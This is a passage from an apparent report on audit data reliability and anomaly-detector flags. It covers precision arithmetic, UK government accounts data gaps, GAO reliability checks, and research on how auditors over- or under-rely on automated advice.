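Most of the gap in precision between A and B comes from f, the share of sound entries that the detector flags. If the detector caught 80% of the wrong entries at B, as it does at A, but still flagged 5% of the sound ones, B's precision would rise only from 2.3% to 3.1%. If it still caught 60% of the wrong entries but flagged only 1% of the sound ones, precision would be 10.7%.

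The strength of a flag as evidence is r/f, where r is the share of wrong entries that are flagged and f is the share of correct entries that are flagged. A flag multiplies the odds that an entry is wrong by this ratio. At A the ratio is 80, so a flag raises the odds from 1:499 to about 1:6. At B the ratio is 12, so a flag raises them to only about 1:42. The absence of a flag is also less reassuring at B, where about one unflagged entry in 1,190 is wrong, compared with one in 2,470 at A.

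A team that checked 60 randomly chosen flags at each auditee would expect to find about eight wrong entries at A and one or two at B. It would have roughly a one in four chance of finding none at B, and could then easily conclude that B's accounts are clean, although they contain the same number of errors as A's.

The recall and false positive rates in this example are invented. The ledger experiments can't supply real ones for B, because Gronewald and colleagues planted anomalies but did not deliberately damage the records. A suitable test would take a ledger with known errors, blank out fields or change codes by a measured amount, and run the detector again. *Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection in tables generally, describes a test of this kind that adds random noise to numbers, deletes values at a chosen rate, rescales some columns, and relabels categories or moves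 them to "unknown", at several levels of severity. On a ledger, the same procedure could show which of these faults do the most harm, though duplicates and missing entries would need separate tests.

### One threshold for a whole government

If the office pools the flags from A and B, 82% of the list comes from B. Dividing 100 reviews between A and B in proportion to their flags would find four or five wrong entries. Doing all 100 at A would find about 14, but nobody would look at B, where the detector misses twice as many errors.

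Raising the threshold for B would reduce its false positives but probably lower recall further, and nobody can calculate by how much without knowing which of B's entries are wrong. Giving each auditee a fixed number of reviews keeps B's flags from filling most of the list but doesn't improve their precision, so the office would still need better records from B.

Ranking auditees by their number of flags would put B first, with more than four times as many as A. B may deserve some extra attention, since a body with poor records may well make more mistakes. But the number of flags is a poor guide to the number of mistakes, because most of B's flags fall on correct entries. If B had 1,000 wrong entries instead of 200, the same detector would flag 5,550 entries instead of 5,110, an increase of less than 9%.

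Missing data can also make an auditee rank as safer. If A left three months out of its export, it would have about a quarter fewer flags. An auditee that sent no data would have no flags and would rank as the safest in the country.

### Councils that send unaudited data, or none

Many English councils have recently sent no data for the UK's whole of government accounts, which combine the finances of more than 10,000 public bodies. In June 2026 the National Audit Office disclaimed its opinion on these accounts for the third year in a row. A disclaimer means the auditor had too little evidence to form an opinion, not that it found the accounts to be wrong. *Step change needed in government financial management*, the office's preview of a February 2026 speech by its head, Gareth Davies, had already called the second disclaimer proof that government too often fails to meet the basic requirements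 of financial management.

The table shows figures for English councils. Those for the first two years come from the National Audit Office, and those for the most recent year come from *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year* (Dunton, 2026).

| Accounts for | Sent audited data | Sent unaudited data | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-23 | 10% | 46% | 44% |
| 2023-24 | 16 councils (4%) | 224 (55%) | 167 (41%) |
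| 2024-25 | 21 councils (5%) | 280 (69%) | 107 (26%) |

The 280 include councils whose own auditors had disclaimed an opinion. More councils now send data, but most of the added data lacks normal audit assurance. This was partly deliberate. According to Civil Service World's *Whole of Government Accounts set to be disclaimed again*, a Treasury official told MPs that the department had put speed ahead of quality by using the figures councils already had instead of waiting for auditors to check them.

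If an audit office had run one detector on the year-end accounts collected from English councils for 2024-25, it would have raised no flags for about a quarter of them because they had sent nothing. For most of the others, no auditor had given assurance on the figures. Year-end accounts don't show how many individual payments are wrong.

The Treasury estimates that missing data led the accounts to overstate net liabilities by £59.2 billion and understate net spending by £14.8 billion. It bases its estimate for each missing body on that body's last submission, so the estimates become less precise with each year that a body does not report. Dunton reports that 55 bodies have submitted nothing for any year since 2020-21. If an audit office filled gaps in a detector's data in the same way, a council that had stopped reporting would look stable. When the council reported again, several years of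 ordinary change would appear in the data at once, and the detector could well flag that change.

Even a council that has caught up may have no reliable earlier year for comparison. In written evidence to Parliament, the Local Government Association reported that 216 of 460 local accounts had disclaimed opinions at the legal deadline of February 2025. Auditors then must do significant extra work to verify the opening balances of the next year's accounts. Until they finish, a detector that looks for large year-on-year changes is comparing against unverified figures.

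Council backlogs are the extreme case, but weaknesses exist elsewhere in government. The National Audit Office's *Spending watchdog reports financial audit insights across government* lists IT controls and the quality of data and reporting among the common issues in its audits, which cover around 400 sets of accounts a year.

### Checks before any detector runs

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) guide *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019) defines data as reliable when they suit the purpose of the audit and are sufficiently complete and accurate. Financial audits that follow GAO's manual don't have to use the guide, because the manual already covers the same ideas, but the guide's tests work for any ledger. GAO also points out that when staff follow up exceptions listed by a system, their work typically depends on the reliability of the list, and the same applies to an auditor following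 up a list of flags.

The auditor should first check that the whole ledger arrived. GAO suggests comparing the number of records in the file with the agency's own total, called a control total. At the roads agency, both should be 412,000. An export that lost 500 entries and repeated 500 others would still have 412,000 records, so the auditor should also compare total debits and credits, preferably month by month.

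She can then reconcile the extract to the accounts. For each account, the opening balance plus the year's postings should equal the closing balance in the published statements. If the statements show €3.1 million spent on gravel but the postings add up to €2.8 million, then €300,000 is either missing from the file or recorded under another account.

Gaps in numbering help locate missing entries. If the entry numbers jump from 20,417 to 20,431, thirteen numbers are missing. The system may have given those numbers to drafts that clerks later cancelled, so the auditor has to ask. Neither a numbering check nor a reconciliation will reveal an invoice that nobody entered, because it never received a number and the published accounts leave it out too.

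The next tests check the contents of the fields. GAO lists missing values in key fields, duplicate records, invalid identifiers, values outside a set range, and dates that fall outside the valid period or in an illogical order. Some of these tests could also serve as fixed rules for finding fraud, so the auditor has to judge from the pattern whether the results suggest fraud or bad data. If three payments are dated before their orders, each is worth investigating, but three thousand such payments probably mean that the date field is broken, and auditors should wait until it is repaired before following up flags based on it.

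Agency officials can explain things that auditors can't learn from testing the data, such as what code 999 stands for or when the account codes changed. GAO recommends interviewing them early, but warns that information from the agency may be biased and should be treated with skepticism.

Tracing compares the file with the documents behind it. To find entries that are wrong or shouldn't be there, the auditor starts from entries in the file and looks for their invoices. To find payments that never reached the ledger, she starts from invoices or delivery notes and looks for the entries. A random sample lets her estimate how common a fault is. If 12 of 150 sampled entries have the wrong supplier code, the best estimate for the whole ledger is 8%, with a plausible range of about 5% to 13%, which is precise enough to show that supplier matches will be unreliable. The same sample would be too small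 to estimate the rate of rare errors reliably, since at a base rate of 0.2% most samples of 150 would contain none.

Documents are not always available. GAO notes that agencies may have destroyed them, or that staff may have typed the data straight into the system. The auditor then has to rely more on the other data tests and on system controls, such as limits on who can change a record.

At the end, the team decides whether the data are sufficiently reliable, not sufficiently reliable or of undetermined reliability. The last category covers cases such as limited access to the source, deleted original files or doubts the team cannot resolve. The decision applies only to one use of the data, and one part of a file can pass while another fails. B's posting dates might be good enough for a weekend rule while its supplier codes are too poor for a data match. The office could then run the rule,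 skip the match and look for supplier information elsewhere. It should also tell whoever reviews the flags which fields failed, because a flag that depends on one of them is much weaker evidence.

In its report on Mexico, the OECD observes that preparing data is typically the most resource-intensive phase, and that the analysis itself takes a smaller share of the time. Preparing data can also produce a result of its own, since GAO allows auditors to recommend changes to an agency's data or systems when the problems are significant and systematic. For B, correcting the supplier codes could easily do more good than reviewing another thousand flags.

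## How reliance and automation bias are measured

Researchers can't judge reliance from an auditor's behaviour alone. They have to compare what she did with whether the tool was right. An auditor who skips most flags may be using her time sensibly at auditee B, where one flag in 43 is right, but the same habit would make her miss real anomalies more often at auditee A, where one in seven is right.

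### Four outcomes

The tool is right or wrong about an item, and the auditor follows it or doesn't.

| | Auditor follows the tool | Auditor does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Correct reliance | Under-reliance |
| Tool is wrong | Over-reliance | Correct override |

The same table covers unflagged items. An auditor who skips an incorrect payment because the tool did not flag it has followed the tool when it was wrong.

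Studies of reliance need to define what counts as following a flag. An auditor who opens the file on a flagged payment and then dismisses the flag has not over-relied on it, but one who reports the payment as irregular without checking has. A study that counts every opened file as acceptance groups these two auditors together.

### Why an acceptance rate is not enough

The simplest measure is the acceptance rate, the share of the tool's outputs that a person accepts. Suppose Marta and Jonas judge the same 100 payments with a tool that is correct on exactly 80 of them. Marta follows the tool on those 80 and overrules it on the other 20. Jonas follows it on 60 of the 80 and on all 20 where it is wrong. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%, but Marta judges all 100 payments correctly and Jonas only 60.

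Researchers can avoid misleading overall figures by reporting results separately for correct and incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who saw only the overall figures might think the explanations had helped people catch the tool's mistakes.

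An acceptance rate also includes decisions the auditor would have made without the tool. To separate these out, researchers ask people for a decision before showing them the tool's output, then let them revise that decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used a procedure like this.

The next table shows invented results for a third auditor, Ines, who decides whether each of 100 payments is sound.

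| Her first decision | Tool | Cases | Final decision matches the tool | Final decision is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 79 | 77 |

Ines agrees with the tool in 79 cases, but in 55 of them she had already reached the same decision alone. The tool could have changed her mind only in the 45 cases where her initial decision differed from its own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible results of such a disagreement. If the tool is right, switching to its answer is correct AI reliance and keeping the initial decision is incorrect self-reliance. If the tool is wrong, switching is over-reliance and keeping the initial decision is correct self-reliance.

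*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives formulas for two rates based on these counts. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of Ines's mistakes that she corrects when the tool is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of her correct decisions that she keeps when the tool is wrong.

$\text{RAIR} = \frac{18}{30} = 0.60 \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{9}{15} = 0.60$

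Older studies count as over-reliance every case in which the final decision matches the tool's wrong output, including the five where Ines was wrong from the start. By that method, she over-relies in 11 of 20 cases (55%) and under-relies in 12 of 80 (15%). If the researcher counts only the cases where she initially disagreed with the tool, both rates are 40%. Ten of the studies in the review used the older method and ten used the newer one, so a reader can't safely compare over-reliance rates from two papers without checking the denominators.

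Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to both versions in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Ines would get 65 payments right alone, the tool gets 80, and Ines with the tool gets 77. If she had switched to the tool's answer every time the two disagreed, she would have been right in 30 of those 45 cases instead of 27. The usual definition would count the other 15 as over-reliance, even though always switching was the better policy.

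Guo and colleagues define reliance as how often a person takes the AI's recommendation when the two disagree, which for Ines is 24 times in 45, or 53%. They compare this rate with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. Some of the person's loss relative to this benchmark comes from following the tool too often or too seldom, and telling auditors how accurate the tool is may reduce it. The rest comes from following the tool in the wrong cases, where a clearer display of the evidence may help. The losses are measured in payoffs, so a missed fraud can count for more than a wasted hour.

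### Commission and omission

The standard definition of automation bias, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from Mosier and colleagues, covers both forms of over-reliance. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, explains the difference. A commission error means following an automated warning or instruction without verifying it, or despite contradictory information. An omission error means failing to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. An auditor who reports the Saturday payment because the weekend rule flagged it makes a commission error. An auditor who misses the Tuesday payment because no detector flagged it makes an omission error.

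Omission errors leave far less trace in the audit file than commission errors. People also miss problems when they have no tool, so researchers can attribute a miss to the tool only if they know how often people miss the same problem unaided.

Skitka tested reliance on an automated aid with 80 students, who performed a simulated flight task involving 100 events. Some had an aid that announced events but failed to announce six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. This problem would not have been visible in total scores, because the group with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (88.7 against 83.7).

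The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although their instruments contradicted the aid and they knew the instruments were accurate. In a questionnaire afterwards, they estimated that the aid had caught 81% of events, when it had caught 94%. They underrated the aid yet over-relied on it, which is a good reason not to measure reliance by asking people how much they trust a tool.

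*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* uses a similar comparison in medicine. In the study, 120 medical students worked with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none, and the researchers counted omission and commission errors separately. An audit experiment needs an unaided group to measure commission errors as well as omission errors, because auditors without flags also spend time on payments that turn out to be sound.

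### What each measure needs

Some measures require a known right answer and others don't.

| Measure | What the researcher records | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed audit adjustment | The size of the correction the auditor wants in the accounts | Groups that see the same evidence under different conditions |
| Skeptical action | Whether the auditor takes a concrete step, such as requesting a document | A rule for what counts as a step |
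| Weight of advice | How far the auditor's number moves toward the tool's number | A first judgment, and advice that differs from it |
| Over- and under-reliance rates | How often the auditor follows wrong outputs and rejects right ones | Known right answers and, for the newer versions, a first decision |
| Signal detection | The shares of real problems and of sound items that the auditor pursues | Known right answers and many decisions on both kinds of item |

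The size of the adjustment an auditor proposes is a suitable measure of reliance in financial audits. In *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper, the audit firm's evidence implies that a bank has overstated its earnings by $28 million. An auditor who fully accepts that evidence would propose a correction of about that size, and one who sides with the bank would propose none. Most auditors propose an amount in between, for reasons that can include materiality or a wish to avoid an argument, so only the difference between groups is informative. The measure is less useful in compliance audits, because a breach of tender law may leave the accounts correct.

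Skeptical action is easier to record, but a request for a delivery note counts the same whether the auditor reads the note or files it unread. More action is also not always better. Li points out in *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors' data analytics journey* that following up false positives can delay reports, overrun budgets and strain relations with the client.

Weight of advice applies when both the auditor and the tool give a number:

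$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final judgment} - \text{first judgment}}{\text{advice} - \text{first judgment}}$

Suppose an auditor first estimates that the roads agency bought €100,000 of gravel without a proper tender. The tool's estimate is €300,000, and she revises hers to €150,000. Her weight of advice is her €50,000 revision divided by the €200,000 gap between the tool's estimate and her first one, or 0.25. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Her weight of advice is 0.25 whether the true figure is €320,000, in which case she relied on the tool too little, or €90,000, in which case she should not have moved toward its estimate at all.

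The formula also fails when the auditor's first estimate is close to the tool's. If the tool's estimate is €105,000 and she moves from €100,000 to €115,000 for some other reason, the result is 3, which has no sensible meaning. If the two estimates are equal, the formula gives no result. Many anomaly flags are only yes-or-no marks. For those, researchers can use what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to adopt the advice.

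Two-step experiments ask participants for a judgment before showing them the flag. In most audits, the software has scored the ledger before anyone opens a file, so the auditor sees the flag first. Participants who have already studied the case and committed to an answer may be harder to sway, so these experiments could understate over-reliance in practice.

### Signal detection

Signal detection theory separates an auditor's ability to tell problems from sound items, called sensitivity, from her readiness to act. It starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of real problems that she pursues, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that she pursues. Pursuing here means doing extra work on an item after a first look at its file. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

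$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$

$c = -0.5 \times [z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})]$

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for an auditor who pursues problems and sound items equally often. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence she wants before she acts, and is positive if she holds back and negative if she acts readily.

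In an invented example, an auditor judges a set of payments alone and then a comparable set with flags.

| | Alone | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems pursued | 60% | 85% |
| Sound items pursued | 20% | 50% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.095 | 1.036 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.294 | −0.518 |

The tool made the auditor more willing to act but no better at telling problems from sound items. With her original sensitivity and no tool, she would have caught about 86% of the problems if she had pursued half of the sound items. An office that looked only at the rise in problems caught, from 60% to 85%, would probably call the tool a success.

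A lower threshold can still be the right choice. In a file of 1,000 payments with 20 wrong ones, the auditor would catch 12 and pursue 196 sound payments without flags, but catch 17 and pursue 490 with them. Each of the five extra problems caught requires about 59 more fruitless inquiries, which might be acceptable for large frauds but is impossible with a review budget of 60.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best response to an informative alert is to use two thresholds, a lower one for acting on flagged items and a higher one for acting on unflagged items. A single value of c for all items combines the two thresholds, so an experiment should report c separately for flagged and unflagged items.

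Researchers also need to measure the tool's accuracy. A tool that flags items at random can't improve an auditor's sensitivity (d′), her ability to tell problems from sound items. A tool that flags 80% of problems and 20% of sound items has a d′ of 1.68, and an auditor whose d′ is lower when using it would have done better by pursuing exactly what it flagged. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection theory to the advice itself, measuring how well people tell right advice from wrong and how inclined they are to accept advice regardless of its quality. When the AI is more accurate than the person, a general inclination to accept its advice improves results.

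Benk and Miller observed a shift like the one in the example. They asked 290 people, recruited online, to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Those who saw recommendations from an AI that was 70% accurate required less evidence to accept a theme than those who worked alone, but accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly. They conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. However, the participants were lay people, some of whom knew more about the task than others, so the study is weak evidence about professional auditors.

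Each participant in that study made only ten judgments in training and ten in the test, and short tests distort d′. If an auditor catches every problem, the z-score of her hit rate is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common correction that subtracts half a hit. A perfect score on 5 problems then becomes 90%, with a z of 1.28, and a perfect score on 20 becomes 97.5%, with a z of 1.96. The auditor tested on 20 problems looks more sensitive only because her test was longer.

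### The standard audit experiment

Audit researchers typically write a case about a fictional client, create versions that differ in one feature, and randomly assign practicing auditors to one version each. Random assignment should make the groups similar in experience and temperament, so the researchers can attribute a large enough difference in average answers to the feature they changed.

*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* studied 170 senior auditors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years of experience on average. They read about a bank that disagreed with its auditors over the value of the property securing its loans. Some read that the audit firm's contrary evidence came from its human specialists, and others that it came from its AI system. Both groups read the same evidence and the same description of the source's reliability.

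The experiment also varied whether the bank had calculated its values systematically from market data or left them to the judgment of its staff. Comparing the four resulting groups tested whether the source of the evidence mattered more under one method than the other. Each auditor proposed an adjustment, then answered questions that checked whether she had noticed the source and the method.

This design can show that auditors treat the same evidence inconsistently, even when the right answer is unknown. If they propose smaller corrections when the evidence comes from a machine, the source has affected them. But nobody knows the correct allowance for the bank's loan losses, so the experiment cannot measure how far either group was from it. The bank in the case does seem too optimistic, since it used only the two most favourable of three price indices.

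Practicing auditors are hard to recruit, which limits sample sizes. Splitting 170 people into four groups leaves about 42 in each. With a yes-or-no measure, the margin of error for a difference between two groups of that size is about 21 percentage points, so the comparison would probably not detect the effect of a tool that changed the behaviour of one auditor in ten.

Results from small samples are also sensitive to which participants are excluded. The researchers excluded 29 of the 199 auditors for answering the checking questions wrongly. Their main result, that the bank's method mattered more when the contrary evidence came from AI, was significant without those 29 (p = 0.02) but not with them (p = 0.16). The researchers rightly argue that people who didn't notice the source or the method add noise, but excluding people after random assignment can also make the groups less comparable,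 so the study needs repeating with more auditors.

A written case with a single decision cannot show how reliance develops. An auditor may respond very differently to her first flag than to one that follows 40 false positives in a row. Her answer also has no real consequences, because the bank is fictional, no manager will complain and no supervisor will review the file. The case includes neither real accountability, which might make auditors more careful with flags, nor a real deadline, which might make them less careful.

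Trials in which the tool is wrong are the most informative but the hardest to supply. Skitka gave each student six chances to make an omission error. A student who missed two would have a measured error rate of 33%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%. Adding more errors would narrow that range but make the tool unrealistic. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a radiology experiment in which a simulated tool gave 10 correct suggestions and then 12 wrong ones in the next 40, and warns against applying the results directly to practice.

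In experiments on anomaly flags, missed errors are harder to include at a realistic rate than false flags. Most flags at auditees A and B are false positives, so an experiment can easily include realistic examples. But only about one in 1,190 unflagged entries at B is wrong, so a realistic test of omission errors would need more than a thousand unflagged entries to include a single miss.

Perhaps partly for this reason, audit researchers have rarely studied omissions. Li found little audit research on over-reliance and listed auditors' response to missed anomalies as a question for future work. Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko (2022), in *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation*, reviewed 36 articles on technology in external audits and concluded that researchers had not sufficiently examined how analytic tools affect auditors' judgment.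 There is more research on AI advice in general, but it mostly involves people who are not auditors. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants.

### Logs and seeded errors in live audits

Audit offices could collect some of the missing evidence themselves. Their software can record which flags an auditor opened and for how long, which documents she requested, and how she closed each flag. An office might learn from such a log that someone dismissed 200 flags in an afternoon with the same one-line reason, but it couldn't tell how many of those dismissals were mistakes, because the log doesn't record whether each flag was correct.

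An office could get those by having a second auditor re-examine a random sample of closed flags without seeing the first auditor's decision. Checking unflagged entries in the same way takes far more work because so few of them are wrong. At B, a random sample of 300 unflagged entries would contain no wrong entry nearly four times out of five. An office could also hide the flags on a random half of the files during the first review and reveal them afterwards. This would provide an unaided comparison group while still ensuring that auditors see every flag.

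Planting errors can make up for a shortage of known mistakes. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations secretly put deliberate mistakes into an AI tool's output and see whether users reject them, much as companies send fake phishing emails to their own staff. An audit office could test for commission errors by flagging payments it knows are sound, and for omission errors by removing flags from payments it knows are wrong. It would make these changes in a copy of the ledger, never in the auditee's records.

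If 40 auditors each reviewed files in which five wrong payments had their flags removed, the office would have 200 chances to observe an omission. If the auditors found 60% of those payments, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, or somewhat more because results from the same auditor tend to be similar. A second group would need to review the same files with no flags at all, since auditors might have missed some of the other 40% anyway.

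Hunter and colleagues propose drills in which staff are tested with planted mistakes, and illustrate the idea with a hypothetical case about doctors' emails. They warn that a planted mistake can cause real harm if nobody catches it. Staff may also become anxious or start to reject good advice, so the paper recommends explaining each drill to them afterwards. Where an audit office can order officials to repay money, a planted flag that reached a final report could hurt a named person. Replaying a closed audit would avoid that danger, but auditors who know they are in an exercise may check more carefully than usual.

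## Why auditors discount or ignore flags

Research on auditors points to two main causes of under-reliance. Auditors may stop pursuing flags because most earlier ones were false positives, or they may give a result less weight because a machine produced it. A more precise detector would produce fewer false positives but might not reduce distrust of machines.

Auditors can also ignore a flag without believing it is wrong. Mays Business School's *Spotting Problems vs. Taking Action* (2025) describes research by Emily Blum and Richard Hatfield that separates skeptical judgment, which is recognizing a risk, from skeptical action. An auditor who dismisses the flag on the gravel payment may believe the manager's story about the storm, or she may doubt it but decide that asking for the delivery note isn't worth the trouble.

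### When most flags are false positives

In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) tested how practicing auditors respond to red flags (signs of a possible misstatement) from a data analytic tool. They varied how often these flags were false positives and examined the effect of consistently rewarding skepticism. Auditors showed little skepticism when the false-positive rate was higher. Consistent rewards raised skepticism significantly, but not when the false-positive rate was higher and further work on a flag was less likely to find a misstatement.

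The warnings in this experiment came from a tool, which makes it closer to the situation of an auditor with a list of anomaly flags than most research on under-reliance. The paper's abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so an audit office can't use it to estimate how many false positives its staff will tolerate. The paper is still a working paper. Brazel's curriculum vitae, which includes publications up to 2025, lists it as being prepared for a third submission to the journal *Contemporary Accounting Research*.

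Barr-Pulliam and colleagues recommend calibrating tools to produce fewer false positives, though raising the detector's threshold to do so would probably lower recall.

Brazel and other colleagues have also studied whether auditors respond differently to "false positives" and "hit rates". At auditee A, a manager could tell the team that 86% of flags are false positives or that 14% are right. Both figures describe the same precision, so precision could not explain why auditors pursued fewer flags after hearing the first, if they did.

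### The price of an inquiry that finds nothing

Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer (2022), in *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, use the term "costly skepticism" for an appropriate inquiry that finds no misstatement and has a downside, such as extra hours or a strained relationship with the client. Many appropriate inquiries find nothing because material misstatements are rare. The paper cites a study of 160 samples from 51 audits, in which nearly 60% of the samples contained no misstatement at all. Of the auditors in the paper's own experiment, 26% had never detected a material misstatement.

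Supervisors tend to judge an inquiry by its result. In earlier experiments by Brazel and other colleagues, supervisors discouraged costly skepticism even when they acknowledged it was appropriate. They still did not reward it when the auditor had obtained approval beforehand or recorded the reason for the extra hours in the budget file. A 2019 replication by Brazel's team has the phrase "a failed attempt at mitigation" in its title.

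The obvious remedy is to reward auditors for reasonable inquiries whatever they find. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this on 112 audit seniors. Each read a scenario in which she was new to the client and had already made a reasonable inquiry that found nothing. Half received a positive evaluation for that work and half a middling one. They then reviewed the client's sales, which had grown in line with the industry while its number of customers and similar measures had fallen. This was a red flag, because a company that is losing customers does not usually sell more. The researchers varied whether the fall was minor, moderate or severe.

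Auditors who had received an unexpected reward were less likely to act on a red flag, according to *Challenges of encouraging skepticism in financial statement auditors* (2021), a university release on the study. They thought they had been lucky and decided to quit while they were ahead. They could see that the more severe red flags contradicted the client's figures, but they didn't investigate those any more readily, and they were less willing to tell their manager about them.

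The evidence for this explanation comes partly from a questionnaire that auditors completed after making their decision, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. The second experiment, which repeated the test with 36 professional auditors and 52 accounting graduate students, offers some independent support. The professionals responded as before, but students who received the reward became more likely to follow up. Brazel concludes that auditors learn on the job to distrust such rewards. That is plausible, though the groups were small and students differ from auditors in more than work experience.

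In a third experiment, with 71 accounting students, the half who read that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism identified and investigated red flags more often. The abstract of the published *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* describes this effect on students as an effect on auditors. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues provide better evidence that consistent rewards work on practicing auditors, but they found the effect only when false positives were less common.

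Supervisors face similar incentives. In a survey of 127 audit supervisors, those who expected their own superiors to reward them for a subordinate's costly skepticism rated that subordinate higher. Brazel told NC State University that supervisors who can suspend judgment are also more likely to reward appropriate skepticism, because they understand that for each red flag that leads to fraud, several will have innocent explanations.

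The red flag in the costly-skepticism experiments was an inconsistency in the company's own figures, not an alert from software. The results should still apply to anomaly flags if an audit office also treats a fruitless follow-up as wasted time.

### When leaving a flag alone makes sense

Whether a flag is worth pursuing depends on how often flags are right, the cost of the follow-up and the amount at stake. Suppose a follow-up takes €200 worth of working time, and finding a wrong payment is worth the amount of that payment. Following up is then worthwhile for flagged payments above about €1,450 at auditee A, where about one flag in seven is right, and above about €8,500 at auditee B, where one in 43 is right.

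Now suppose her supervisor marks her down for every inquiry that finds nothing, and she would give up €300 to avoid that. If p is the share of flags that are right, C the cost of a follow-up and K the cost to her of a bad mark, the smallest payment she will pursue is:

$\text{minimum amount} = \frac{C + (1-p)K}{p}$

| | Auditee A | Auditee B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum with no penalty | €1,450 | €8,500 |
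| Minimum with a €300 penalty | €3,300 | €21,000 |

If a €3,000 payment is flagged at A, the penalty deters the auditor from pursuing it, so a supervisor who reliably removed the penalty would change her decision. At B, she would not pursue it even without the penalty. This matches the finding that consistent rewards helped only when the false-positive rate was lower. However, the amounts are invented, and the auditors in the experiment may have acted for other reasons.

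Ignoring a flag can be sensible or harmful. In the example, leaving the €3,000 payment at B is a reasonable use of time. A flagged payment of €15,000 at B would be worth pursuing for the office, but not for an auditor who expects the penalty. If she skips it, the problem is how the office evaluates her work, and a better detector would only partly correct that problem.

An auditor can't settle every case with a calculation like this, because small sums can be material too. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer also point out that auditing standards require auditors to respond to signs of a possible misstatement, even though most such signs prove innocent. An office can limit how many flags its staff pursue, but an auditor who has found contradictory documents in a file can't dismiss them just because most flags are false positives.

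### The same evidence from a person or a machine

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice more when it comes from a machine than when the same advice comes from a person. The main audit experiments on it concern complex estimates, such as how much a bank will lose on its loans.

A flag on a transaction points the auditor to a place to look, and the invoice or delivery note can often show whether anything is wrong. Advice on an estimate, such as a bank's future losses, is harder to check because no document can show what the losses will be. In that case the AI system supplies an alternative to management's figure, and an auditor who discounts it moves closer to the figure management wants.

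Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, published the final version of the bank experiment that first appeared as *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*. In that experiment, the audit firm's evidence, attributed to either human specialists or an AI system, implied a $28 million correction to the bank's earnings. The earlier version reports these average proposed adjustments, in millions of dollars:

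| How the bank valued the property | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Systematically, from market data | 19.81 | 11.20 |
| By staff judgment | 22.13 | 19.94 |

When the bank's method was systematic, auditors with the AI evidence proposed adjustments 43% smaller than those with the specialists' evidence. They asked for 40% of the $28 million, while the other group asked for 71%. When the bank relied on staff judgment, the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

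The researchers attribute this to how people weigh conflicting evidence. Auditors rated the bank's evidence as better when its method was systematic, whether or not the contrary evidence came from AI. But this higher rating led to smaller adjustments only when the contrary evidence came from AI. The auditors therefore seem to have discounted the AI when they weighed the two sides, not when they first judged the bank's evidence.

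The systematic method could also be biased, because the bank chose which price indices to use, and replacing a single index would have changed the estimated property value for every loan. Auditors who discounted the AI evidence were more willing to accept an optimistic estimate from management, so their distrust of the software favoured the client, even if it felt like skepticism.

The published abstract reports that auditors made smaller adjustments overall when the evidence came from AI, particularly when management used relatively objective inputs. The effect of the bank's method is less certain because, in the earlier version, its statistical significance depended on which auditors the researchers excluded. Only 4% of the participants had used an AI system on an audit, so the experiment mostly measured reactions to an unfamiliar technology. Auditors who now use AI regularly may respond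 differently.

### Algorithms that learn and algorithms that stay fixed

In the working paper *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford (2023) tested whether the kind of algorithm matters. A static algorithm always uses the same factors and weights, while a learning algorithm changes them as new data arrive. The researchers gave 100 auditors, who averaged 7.5 years' experience, a case about an oil and gas company that had reduced the value of a drilling patent by $13.2 million. The audit firm's software implied a further reduction of $10.5 million. Some auditors read that the software could learn, and others read that it was static.

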